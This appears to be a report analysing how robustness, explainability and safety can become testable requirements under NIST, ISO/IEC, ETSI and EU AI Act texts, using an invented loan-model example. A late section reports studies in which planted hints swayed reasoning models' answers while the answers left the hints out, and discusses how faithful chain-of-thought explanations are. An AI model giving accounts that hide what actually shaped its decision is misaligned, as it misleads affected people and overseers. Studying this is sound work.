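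| Document | What robustness means | What a tester would do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723, used by NIST | Performance holds "under a variety of circumstances" | Choose several changed conditions and measure performance in each |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Performance holds "under any circumstances" | Test everything, which is impossible, or choose some conditions and name them |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | The degree to which performance holds, as a part of reliability | Report a figure, alongside other measures of reliability |
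| AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate level", with as much resilience as possible | Introduce errors and faults, check the backups, and argue that the result is appropriate |

No finite set of tests can show that performance holds under all circumstances, though a single failure would disprove it. If 10,000 randomly chosen applications produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A bank that handles a million applications a year might then see 300 failures. Even this limit applies only to applications like those in the sample, which can't include any from a future recession.

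A model that decides by tossing a fair coin nearly meets the definition. On average it is right half the time in a boom, in a recession, and when applicants mistype their incomes, so its average performance doesn't drop. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless the supplier also says how well the model performed to begin with.

The AI Act splits what an engineer might treat as one subject. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15(4), on robustness, as covering unintended problems and Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate ones. If an applicant who earns $40,000 types $48,000, the model receives the same number whether he did it by mistake or on purpose, but a mistake is a question of robustness and a deliberate entry is arguably one of cybersecurity.

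ISO and IEC, by contrast, count resistance to deliberate attacks as a kind of robustness. The bank can run one set of tests and use NIST's taxonomy to name the attacks, but it should record which paragraph of Article 15 each result supports.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. If a loan model that retrains on its own customers initially rejects too many seasonal workers, it will collect few of the repayment records that could correct the error. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, but a tester who only feeds the model altered applications would not detect it.

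### How the ISO/IEC 24029 series tests for robustness

The ISO/IEC 24029 series gives the most detailed guidance, but it covers only neural networks. A bank's decision-tree loan model is outside its scope, though the bank could still use most of the methods. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, applies several of the same concepts to decision trees and rule-based systems.

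ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) is Part 1 of the series, a technical report that describes three kinds of method:

- Statistical methods measure performance on chosen datasets.
- Formal methods prove a mathematical property for every input in a defined range.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, for example in a field trial at two branches.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the European adoption of this report. It contains background and no requirements, and the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal, so it is not a harmonised standard. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly calls it one, and suppliers might make the same mistake.

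Formal methods are the subject of Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). In the usual notation, a formal tool tries to prove that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an application, f(x) is the model's decision on it, and x′ is a changed version of the application. The distance between the two versions is ‖x′ − x‖, and ε is the largest change considered. If the applicant earns $40,000 and only income changes, by up to 2%, the proof has to cover every income from $39,200 to $40,800.

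Suppose the model adds five points to an applicant's score for each $1,000 of income and approves anyone who scores at least 620. (All figures for the loan model in this section are invented.) A change of up to 2% moves this applicant's income by at most $800 and her score by at most four points. If she scores 630, her score can't fall below 626, so the tool has proved that the decision is stable. If she scores 622, her score drops to 618 at an income of $39,200, so the tool has found a counterexample.

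A neural network is harder to analyse because its score doesn't rise in a straight line. One technique, abstract interpretation, calculates outer limits for the network's possible output, but these limits are often too wide. For the applicant with 630 points, it might show only that her score stays between 612 and 648. Even if the true minimum is 626, this range doesn't rule out a refusal, so the result is inconclusive.

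A computer can easily try all 1,601 whole-dollar incomes between $39,200 and $40,800 without such a tool. But if ten fields on the form could each take 1,601 values, there would be about 10³² combinations, which is too many to try.

A proof of this kind is local, meaning it covers one applicant and small changes to her data. Proofs for 1,000 past applicants don't guarantee anything about the next one. Part 2 also describes global properties, which hold for all possible inputs but are harder to specify. Even a global proof wouldn't show whether the decisions were right.

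Statistical methods estimate how often the decision stays the same, or how much performance falls, instead of proving robustness. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers them. According to ISO, it is still a draft, although voting on it has closed. It repeats the phrase "under any circumstances" but treats it as a general goal with several narrower properties behind it, which is sensible because testers can measure those properties.

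The draft describes two main tests. In one, the tester measures how much performance drops from normal to changed conditions. In the other, the tester makes a specific change to many inputs and counts how often the model responds wrongly. For both, the organisation must set a threshold beforehand, and the system counts as robust in that respect if the result is below it.

### The loan model under two tests

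The bank first measures how much the model's performance drops. It checks how often the model correctly predicts repayment on ordinary applications, then in three changed conditions. It has decided in advance to permit a drop of five percentage points.

| Condition | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applications | 90% | |
| Mistyped and missing entries | 87% | 3 |
| Applications from a recession | 86% | 4 |
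| More self-employed applicants | 84% | 6 |

The model passes if the test uses the average drop, which is (3 + 4 + 6) / 3, or about 4.3 points, but fails if it uses the worst drop, which is 6 points. A company selling the model would presumably report only the average.

The largest drop can come from a change in who applies, even if the data contain no mistakes. Suppose the model is right about 95% of employees and 75% of self-employed people. If a quarter of applicants are self-employed, its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 75 = 90%. If their share rises to 55%, accuracy falls to 84%, although the model hasn't changed. ISO/IEC give a similar example, in which a speech recogniser is used on a different mix of men and women, and treat this as a matter of robustness.

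Under the draft of Part 3, the bank couldn't rely on the average alone. Testers must consider each kind of change separately whenever possible, and must also test meaningful combinations, such as a recession combined with mistyped incomes. But the bank could still set different thresholds for different conditions. If it had allowed a seven-point drop for a change in the mix of applicants, and justified this in its documentation, the model would have passed every test.

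The bank also chose to measure accuracy, which gives equal weight to wrongly refusing a good applicant and wrongly approving a bad one. Out of 1,000 ordinary applications, the model might make 50 errors of each kind. With mistyped entries, it might make 110 wrongful refusals and only 20 wrongful approvals, which is 130 errors and an accuracy of 87%. Wrongful refusals would have more than doubled, but judged by accuracy this looks like the mildest of the three conditions.

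Tamponi and colleagues call this choice the "robustness of what", as opposed to the "robustness to what". Their example is a video filter for children, which should keep out harmful videos even if it blocks some harmless ones. A system that looks for shoplifters might accept some false alarms to catch most thieves. A lender and a loan applicant would probably disagree about which errors matter more in lending.

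For the second test, the bank takes 10,000 applications and changes the stated income in each by a random amount of up to 2% either way. The decision stays the same in 9,400 cases, or 94%. The standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000), about 0.24 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93.5% to 94.5%. If the bank requires at least 95% of decisions to stay the same, the model fails, and the failure is unlikely to be due to chance in which applications were chosen.

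If the bank tested only 400 applications and 376 decisions stayed the same, the rate would also be 94%, but the interval would run from about 91.7% to 96.3%. The bank then couldn't pass or fail the model with any confidence. An auditor should therefore ask how many applications the bank tested as well as what percentage passed.

The size of the change matters at least as much. If applicants are spread evenly around the cut-off, halving the largest change to 1% roughly halves the number of decisions that flip, from 600 to 300. The model would then score 97% and pass.

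The result also depends on whether the tester makes random changes or searches for the most damaging one. About half of all random changes would flip the decision for an applicant right at the cut-off, but hardly any would for an applicant almost 2% away. On average, a random change flips about a quarter of the decisions that could be flipped. The 600 flipped decisions would therefore suggest that about 2,400 applicants are close enough to the cut-off for their decisions to flip, and a tester who searched for the worst change for each applicant would report only 76% stability. The same model could score 76%, 94% or 97% depending on the test, and each figure would be accurate.

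A great practical advantage of the stability test is that a bank can run it without estimating who would have repaid. But a stable model can still be wrong. ISO/IEC point out in Part 1 that a stable system may not be robust and that a robust system may be unstable. A model that refuses everybody, for example, is perfectly stable. Some of the 600 flips may also be correct, since a lender that requires a minimum income has to set a cutoff somewhere.

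### Passing by declining to decide

A system can also count as robust if it recognises when it faces a situation it cannot handle. NIST requires robust systems to perform well in expected settings and to minimise potential harm in unexpected ones. The preamble of the AI Act, which AESIA quotes, mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside set boundaries. The draft of Part 3 allows for handing control to a human operator.

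Passing uncertain cases to people is a good idea for lending, but it can make a test result misleading. In the condition with more self-employed applicants, the model makes 1,600 errors in 10,000 applications. If it passes its 2,000 least certain cases to loan officers, and these include 1,000 of the errors, it makes 600 errors in the remaining 8,000. Its accuracy on those cases is 92.5%, higher than in ordinary conditions. The bank can now call the model robust, although its loan officers have 2,000 more applications to review. A buyer should ask what share of cases the model hands over and how accurately people decide them.

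### Which document fixes which choice

Four choices decided whether the loan model passed. The table shows how far the existing documents settle them.

| Choice | In the loan example | What the documents fix |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Bad entries, a recession, more self-employed applicants | Article 15 names errors, faults and inconsistencies; under the draft of Part 3, the organisation specifies its own conditions |
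| Distance | Income changes of up to 2% | No figure; under Part 2, the organisation has to define the range |
| Average or worst case | A pass on the average, a fail on the worst case | Part 2 covers every input in the range; the draft of Part 3 requires separate results where possible; NIST and the AI Act leave this open |
| Threshold | A drop of 5 points, or 95% of decisions unchanged | No figure; NIST leaves it to human judgement, the draft of Part 3 to the organisation, and the AI Act says "appropriate" |

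The choice between average and worst case is the only one any of these documents comes close to settling. An organisation can make the other three choices badly and still comply, as long as it records its reasons where the documents require it.

Part 1 describes a workflow in which the tester states goals, plans and runs the tests, analyses the results and decides whether the system met the goals. If it didn't, the tester goes back to an earlier step, and may add goals or change the metrics. This is reasonable while engineers are still developing a model, because a failed test often reveals that the test was badly designed. But it would let the bank replace "worst drop" with "average drop" after seeing the results. The draft of Part 3 is better on this point because it requires the threshold to be set first. Anyone reviewing a test report should ask how many rounds of testing preceded it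 and what changed between them.

The planned European standard on robustness is EN 18229-5, the fifth part of the trustworthiness framework. Work on it began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body. The entry lists no draft for sale, so the bank can't yet plan around the standard's thresholds, if it sets any.

The number prEN 18229-2 is ambiguous. An earlier draft with that number was titled "Accuracy and robustness", and in December 2025 AESIA expected it to become the basis for assessing both. JTC 21 seems to have split it since then, because DIN also lists a new part on accuracy alone, and Portail Qualité gives the number 18229-2 to a standard on transparency. DIN's entry for that number combines the old title with a summary about transparency. A supplier who claims to have followed "prEN 18229-2" should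 be able to say which text they used.

Even a finished European standard may not set numerical pass marks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission accepted in its original request that standards can't cover every purpose, and asked for at least a range of technical options with guidance on applying them. A bank might therefore get a list of suitable tests and still have to choose its own pass mark.

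Tamponi and colleagues want to add more specific layers beneath the general standards. Each field, such as lending or medical imaging, would have its own list of relevant disturbances, with suitable tests for each. The European standards bodies would also keep a shared repository of methods, and companies could propose additions between official updates.

Their main argument is persuasive. They compare two studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. The kidney cancer researchers attacked their model with six kinds of manipulated image. The tuberculosis researchers trained theirs on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A standard that prescribed only one of these tests would have missed the main concern of the other study.

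The case against more layers is mostly practical. JTC 21 is already late with its general standards, and writing one for each field would need many more experts. Companies might also propose tests that their own products pass. A list of disturbances for lending still seems worth having, because banks face many of the same ones, such as recessions, and it would be wasteful for each bank to identify them separately.

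### Whether a test predicts behaviour in real use

A good test result is useful to a buyer only if the model behaves similarly after the sale. In Part 1, ISO/IEC caution that results can vary with the test data, that there is no general method for judging whether a dataset is relevant, and that a test is unlikely to include a wide enough variety of inputs to guarantee performance.

Tamponi and colleagues add that benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, can fail to reflect changes in data and may be out of date within months. They recommend supplementing them with trials in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems in realistic conditions under an authority's supervision. Their argument is conceptual. They don't track whether models that passed robustness tests did better in use than models that failed, which is the evidence a buyer would most want.

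The bank can collect some of this evidence itself. Under the draft of Part 3, an organisation must regularly gather representative data once the system is running and check it against the thresholds from the original tests. Suppose the bank predicted 84% accuracy if the share of self-employed applicants reached 55%. If the share reaches that level and accuracy is only 79%, the test missed something, perhaps that the newly self-employed are less experienced than those in the old data. A buyer should ask for such comparisons, because a supplier whose past predictions were close deserves more trust than one with a longer list of tests.

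The comparison is slow because the bank may need three years to learn whether people repaid their three-year loans. By then, it will probably have retrained the model. In the meantime, it can watch for warning signs, such as a change in the mix of applicants or in the share of decisions that flip when incomes change slightly.

### What changes with language models

Language models are neural networks, so the 24029 series covers them in principle, but its methods work best when inputs are numbers and the output is a simple decision. Neither is true of a model that reads a customer's email and writes a reply.

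The first difficulty is measuring how far apart two inputs are. An income of $40,400 is 1% away from $40,000, but the difference between two sentences has no obvious percentage. AESIA illustrates one solution with a system that detects false reports. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each with words drawn at random from a large Spanish word list, and checks whether the classification stays the same. If one of the ten words replaced in a 200-word report is "not", the report may now mean the opposite, and a good system should change its answer.

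The draft of Part 3 has more careful examples, based on a method called CheckList. Testers swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors or add random web addresses to the end of a post. Neither change should affect the result. They can also add a cheerful phrase to a review and check that the system doesn't rate it noticeably less positive. These tests are easier to interpret because the tester knows in advance how the system should respond.

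They still assume the output is a label or a score. If the bank uses a language model to write its refusal letters, two letters can differ in every sentence and both be correct, so f(x′) = f(x) is the wrong requirement. A better test is whether both letters give the same reason for the refusal. Somebody then has to judge whether "insufficient income" and "repayments too high for your salary" are the same reason, and two people may disagree.

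Many language models also give different answers to the same input, so the bank needs a baseline. Suppose the stated reason changes in 4% of cases when the bank runs the same application twice, and in 7% when it adds typing errors. The typing errors then account for only about three percentage points. A report that gave only the 7% would overstate their effect, although a wrong reason matters to the applicant whatever caused it.

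Testers can also add information that should be irrelevant. The bank, for example, could add that the applicant owns a dog. Tamponi and colleagues mention MedFuzz, which inserts misleading details about patients into medical questions to see whether a language model changes its answer. But they find that existing and planned robustness standards largely don't cover generative and general-purpose models. The draft of Part 3 refers to ISO/IEC 23282 for measuring performance on language tasks, and that standard was still under development in July 2026.

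Formal proof is harder still. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that weighs every part of a text against the other parts, and Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard describes this weighing as the most challenging part to verify. Part 2 also describes a method that breaks each layer into simpler steps. But a proof also needs a bounded range of inputs, and the number of valid English sentences is infinite, so the tester has to set a limit, such as a maximum length or a fixed list of permitted word changes.

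If the bank let an AI agent update customer files, it would also need to know whether any sequence of actions could lead to a bad outcome, such as deleting a repayment record. ISO and IEC call this property reachability. The draft of Part 3 recommends statistical tests of it only when the range of possible outputs is small enough to explore properly. An agent that can write any text and click any button has far too many possible outputs for that, so the bank would be wiser to restrict what the agent is allowed to delete.

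## Turning "explainable" into a requirement

Definitions of "explainable" vary even more than those of "robust". Some apply to a single decision and others to the whole system, and a false explanation can satisfy several of them.

### The competing vocabularies

In the AI RMF, NIST separates transparency (what happened in the system), explainability (how the system made a decision) and interpretability (why it made that decision and what the result means to the user). For a refused loan, the applicant's score is the "what", the formula behind the score is the "how", and her missed payments might be the "why".

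The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) uses "explainability" to mean both explainability and interpretability, so that a company can use the document whichever word its regulator prefers. It defines a system as explainable if a given audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. The loan model could therefore be explainable to the bank's engineers but not to its customers, so a supplier who calls a model explainable should name the audience.

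ETSI prefers "explicability", on the grounds that "explainability" is not a commonly accepted word in UK English. Its technical specification TS 104 224, *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), describes the two words as interchangeable but defines them differently. An action is explicable if people can account for it or understand it. Under a definition taken from ISO/IEC 22989, a system is explainable if it expresses the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. For example, a log entry showing that version 3 of the model refused an application at 10:04 lets people account for the refusal, but doesn't include the factors behind it.

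| Document | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | What happened | How the system made the decision | Why, and what the result means to the user |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | The right people receive appropriate information about the system | A given audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour | Same as explainability |
| ETSI TS 104 224 | An action is open to inspection, with nothing hidden | The system expresses the important factors; for "explicability", people can account for an action or understand it | Not defined |

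ISO/IEC also separate two meanings of "black box". A closed box gives outsiders only its outputs, while an opaque box can't be understood even with full access. If the bank sells a one-line formula through an online interface and keeps the formula secret, it is selling a closed box, and a better contract could require it to disclose the formula. A neural network with millions of published parameters is an opaque box, and a contract can't make it understandable.

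### Whether an explanation has to be true

Writing for NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for systems that need to be explainable:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience understands them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect why or how the system produced its output.
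- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Only the explanation accuracy principle requires an explanation to be true. A bank would satisfy the first two principles if it sent every refused applicant a letter giving clear but false reasons.

Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. A model can correctly refuse a loan to somebody who would have defaulted, while the refusal letter gives a reason that played no part in the decision. When they wrote, researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

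ISO/IEC are more permissive. They distinguish a rationale, which identifies what actually affected the decision, from a justification, which only has to be sufficient grounds for it. An explanation can express either. Suppose the loan model ignores an applicant's other debts, and the lender notices after refusing her that they take up 60% of her salary. A letter citing those debts could count as an explanation, because they could count as a justification even though they played no part in the decision.

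They also allow an explanation for end users to put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is sensible up to a point, because an applicant can do more with one clear reason than with a list of 400 parameters. But leaving out detail is very different from giving a reason the model never used, so a buyer should ask which one a supplier means by "simplified".

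ETSI's EN 304 223 is less strict, since it only recommends explainable or interpretable outputs and defines neither word. The recommendation is also meant to help loan officers, not applicants.

### What the AI Act asks for, and from whom

The AI Act imposes two duties on different companies. The first, in *Article 13*, requires the bank to design the model so that the lenders who use it, whom the Act calls deployers, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The bank must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".

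NIST's distinctions don't help much in reading this duty. The article uses the verb "interpret", which suggests NIST's "why", but Recital 72, the corresponding part of the Act's preamble, calls for deployers to understand how the system works.

The instructions have to describe the model's ability to help explain its output, but only "where applicable". A bank could argue that its model has no such ability and so there is nothing to describe. The bank would still have to make the output interpretable, because that general duty isn't limited to "where applicable".

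The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the applicant her own right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She has to ask the lender, which may have bought the model and know little about it. A lender that buys a model should therefore make sure the contract entitles it to the information it needs to answer her.

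Article 86 does not say that explanations must be "correct", the word Article 13 uses for the instructions. A court would hardly accept a false explanation as meaningful, but a drafter turning Article 86 into a test would have to add an explicit accuracy requirement.

The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, describes the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An algorithm had rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain the rating, partly to protect its trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her rating.

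BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to meet the same standard, with enough detail for people to recognise a violation of their rights and complain about it. Such an explanation would contain much more than a list of reasons, and could include whether anyone validated the model and whether a human supervised it. BEUC asked the EU for guidelines to this effect, and warned that without them the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

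It is also unclear when applicants can first use Article 86. The amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list it among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify uses such as lending as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so a lender could argue that no loan model is legally high-risk until then. The exemption for systems already on the market also seems to cover Article 86, so a lender using an old copy of the model may not owe explanations under the AI Act at all.

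The European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. According to StandICT.eu's online catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2*, the draft contains requirements as well as terminology and isn't specific to any sector. It is therefore unlikely to specify what a letter about a loan should include.

### What ETSI requires in writing

TS 104 224 is the most concrete of these documents, because ETSI turns explicability into a list of things to write down. The system's documentation shall include:

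- the system's purpose and the role of AI in achieving it, in terms that a layperson can understand
- where the data comes from, and how the developer verifies that the source is authentic
- what each data source is for
- who is liable for correcting errors in each part of the system.

ETSI strongly recommends, but does not require, a description of how the developer checks the quality of the data, including how it finds and corrects bias.

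The specification also requires the documentation to identify which events the running system logs, and each record must contain enough information to show what triggered the event. ETSI doesn't expect a detailed record of every decision, since this could overload a fast system. That is a poor trade-off for lending, because if an applicant asks about a refusal six months later and the bank has since retrained the model, nobody can reconstruct the reason without her original data and the old version of the model.

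Developers must also publish the accuracy they expect, and ETSI suggests using precision and recall. For a loan model, precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, and recall is the share approved among all applicants who would repay. Both measure the accuracy of decisions, and TS 104 224 has no measure for the accuracy of explanations, although it describes explicability as being able to "show your working". It mentions technical methods for explaining individual decisions but doesn't require any of them.

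A bank could therefore complete every mandatory item in ETSI's documentation list without being able to tell any applicant why the model refused her.

### One refusal, explained six ways

Suppose the loan model is a simple formula (the figures are invented):

score = 2 × income in tens of thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments + years in current job

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 8. An applicant earns €40,000, has missed two payments and has been in her job for three years. She scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 + 3 = 5, so the bank refuses her.

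The bank can explain this by comparing her with the average applicant, who scores 13.5.

| Factor | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight × difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000s) | 4 | 4.5 | 2 × (−0.5) | −1 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −3 × 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Years in job | 3 | 6 | 1 × (−3) | −3 |
| Total | | | | −8.5 |

The missed payments account for more than half of the difference, and her income for only about an eighth.

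The bank could also give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. She would have scored exactly 8 with one fewer missed payment, €15,000 more income, or three more years in her job. All three explanations are true, but they aren't equally useful. She can't undo a missed payment, and few people can raise their salary by more than a third, so her best option may be to stay in her job and apply again.

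The table compares six things that the bank might hand over.

| What the bank provides | NIST's question | Accurate, under the four principles? | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | ETSI TS 104 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You scored 5 and needed 8" | What | Yes, but with almost no detail | Mostly transparency | Suitable for a log |
| The formula and the pass mark | How | Yes | A rationale that people can apply in their heads | Shows the working, but not required |
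| The three contributions | Why | Yes, compared with the average applicant | An explanation of one decision, based on its inputs | Fits the definition of explainability, but not required |
| "One missed payment fewer would have been enough" | Why | Yes, though it doesn't reveal the process | An explanation that favours comprehension and control | Gives one factor; not required |
| "Your other debts are too high" | Appears to answer why | No, because the formula ignores debts | A justification, if the debts are sufficient grounds | Hides the real working |
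| The model's purpose, data sources and liable party | None, for this decision | Yes, but only about the system | Transparency | Mandatory |

For Article 13, the formula is the best of the six, because a loan officer can use it to check any score by hand. For Article 86, the contributions seem closest to the "main elements" of the decision. The lender would also have to explain the model's role, for instance whether the loan officer could have overruled it.

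### Accurate explanations can still conflict

Each factor's contribution depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the bank compares her with somebody who only just passed, with an income of €35,000, one missed payment and four years in the job. That person scores 7 − 3 + 4 = 8. The applicant's income now contributes +1, her missed payments −3 and her years in the job −1. The bank could therefore correctly tell her either that her income counted against her or that it counted in her favour, even though the decision and the formula are the same.

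Neither NIST's four principles nor TS 104 224 specifies which comparison to use. A bank could choose one that makes an embarrassing factor look unimportant, so an auditor should check that the bank settled on its comparison before sending any letters.

Most lenders would use a model more complicated than a three-part formula, and many explain it by building a simpler model that imitates it. Suppose the two models reach the same decision for 95% of applicants. For the other 5%, the bank would be explaining a decision that its actual model didn't make. ISO/IEC call the agreement between the two models behavioural accuracy, and a tester can measure it easily.

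But high behavioural accuracy doesn't prove that the reasons are right. If the real model relies on postcodes and the imitation relies on income, the two may agree on nearly everyone because richer people live in certain areas. The letters would then give income as the reason for refusals that were based on postcodes, which could conceal unlawful discrimination.

Good explanations can also reveal how a model works. Phillips and colleagues ask how many explanations a user would need to understand the whole system, and note that counterfactuals can protect intellectual property because they needn't reveal the model's workings. But a single letter could reveal the formula above. If it lists all three changes and each brings the score exactly to the pass mark, a reader who guesses that the model is a weighted sum can work out how much each factor counts and who will pass.

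ETSI answers with a principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A credit score has no key, but the bank can get much the same protection by verifying incomes and employment dates, so that knowing the formula doesn't help a dishonest applicant. ETSI concedes that ways to make a model open without making it easy to steal are still under study.

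### When a language model gives its own reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning, which makes them look easy to explain. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer but the stated reasoning doesn't mention it, they usually count the reasoning as unfaithful.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applied such tests to several families of reasoning models, which write a long working text before their answer. In three models, the hint nearly always appeared in the working text and almost never in the answer.

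| Model | Hint appears in working text | Hint appears in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These figures come from a keyword search, so they measure the gap only roughly. A gap this large would still matter to a bank that used such a model to assess applications, because applicants would see only the answer. If a broker's note in the file swayed the model, the reasoning text might mention the note while the letter to the applicant left it out. The study also found that reasoning was less faithful when hints applied social pressure, as a friendly note from a branch manager might, than when they involved breaking rules.

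The measurements are unreliable. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to judge whether the reasoning was faithful. A language model acting as judge gave an overall faithfulness rate of 69.7%, while a method combining text patterns with another language model gave 82.6%. On hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. If a standard required 75% faithfulness, the choice of method would decide whether these models passed.

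*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests are wrong to treat reasoning as unfaithful just because it doesn't mention the hint. It also warns that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it. The researchers gave three fairly small models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, questions from three sets of reasoning problems. They added a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, chosen at random from those the model had not picked, and looked only at cases in which the model switched to that answer.

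The objection is fair for explanations in general. A letter that mentions the applicant's missed payments and job history but not her income is incomplete, but not a lie. Omissions matter more in lending than in quizzes, though, because the missing factor may make the refusal unlawful. If a model refused an applicant partly because of her sex, a letter that listed only her missed payments would mislead her by leaving out the reason she most needed to know.

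### Documentation or testing

There is a good case that standards can require only documentation. An assessor can check objectively whether a document names the source of the data, but whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who reads it. Phillips and colleagues themselves write that no single explanation suits everyone. A premature test could also do harm, because companies would write letters to pass it rather than to inform applicants. In *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, Cadzow (2025) describes TS 104 224 as giving "support to claims of explainability", which is a modest and realistic aim.

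The argument against stopping there is that people act on explanations. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a face examiner who gets advice from an algorithm about which parts of a face are useful. If the advice misrepresents which parts matter, the examiner may reach the wrong conclusion. The refused applicant faces a similar risk. If the bank wrongly told her that €10,000 more income would be enough, she might take a second job, reapply with a score of 7, and be refused again, leaving her worse off than if she had received no explanation.

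Which side is right depends on the type of model. The claim that nobody can test explanations is wrong for the loan formula. A tester can take 1,000 refusal letters, change each application as its letter recommends, and run the model again. A standard could require at least 995 of those applications to succeed. This test would catch the letter about €10,000 in seconds, and it works on any model the tester can query, including an opaque one. It covers only counterfactual explanations, but applicants are most likely to act on those.

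The sceptics are right for now about the reasons a language model gives for its own decisions. Two methods that disagree by almost 13 points can't support a pass mark. A standard could still require the bank to take its reasons from the score calculation and use the language model only to put them into words. An assessor could then compare each letter with the calculation, without judging whether the language model's reasoning was faithful.

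Another option is to restrict which models can be used. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Phillips and colleagues summarise, argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't use an opaque model unless someone can prove that no interpretable model is as accurate. Other researchers believe that interpretable models tend to be less accurate. Rudin's condition is too strict for a standard, since a bank can't prove that no such model exists. But a standard could require the bank to build the best interpretable model it can, test it and the opaque model on the same applications, and publish the difference in accuracy. If the opaque model were only slightly more accurate, the bank would have to justify giving up reliable explanations for a small gain.

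## Turning "safe" into a requirement

The AI RMF takes its definition of safety, like its definition of robustness, from ISO/IEC TS 5723. As NIST quotes the definition, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". The definition does not specify who sets those conditions or how likely a harm must be before it counts as a danger.

### What "defined conditions" leaves out

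The phrase works well for a product with a single use. A ladder may be safe for one person weighing up to 150 kilograms, and the manufacturer isn't to blame if three people climb it at once. The bank can likewise define the conditions for its loan model as personal loans of up to $30,000 for applicants with at least two years of credit history. A lender that uses the model to approve mortgages is using it outside those conditions.

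A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots, has no comparable list of conditions. The same model might draft a refusal letter, advise somebody with chest pains and write software for a water utility. Its developer could define the conditions narrowly, perhaps as lawful use by adults who check every answer, but then almost any failure would fall outside them and the model would still count as safe. If the conditions covered everything people might type, it would be impossible to test them all.

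A definition of safety that covers only intended use works worst for deliberate misuse. Somebody who asks a model how to make a nerve agent isn't using it as the developer intended, so a helpful answer has no bearing on the model's safety under that definition. The AI Act partly closes this gap by requiring providers of high-risk systems to also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, adds that such misuse can be intentional.

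The list of harms also omits discrimination. A loan model that refused everyone from one ethnic group would endanger nobody's life or health, and arguably nobody's property, since the applicants never had the money. It could be safe in this sense and still break the law on discrimination. NIST covers discrimination separately, under fairness, so a supplier who advertises only that its loan model is "safe" as NIST defines it has promised applicants very little.

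### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the AI RMF, each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) argues that such a framework governs whether risk management happens, not what the testing reveals. EN 304 223 also leaves the decision to the company. It requires operators to apply controls to the risks they find "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", based on considerations that include cost.

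Article 9 of the AI Act requires a continuous and systematic risk management process throughout a high-risk system's life, as *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set beforehand. Any risk that remains, called residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable".

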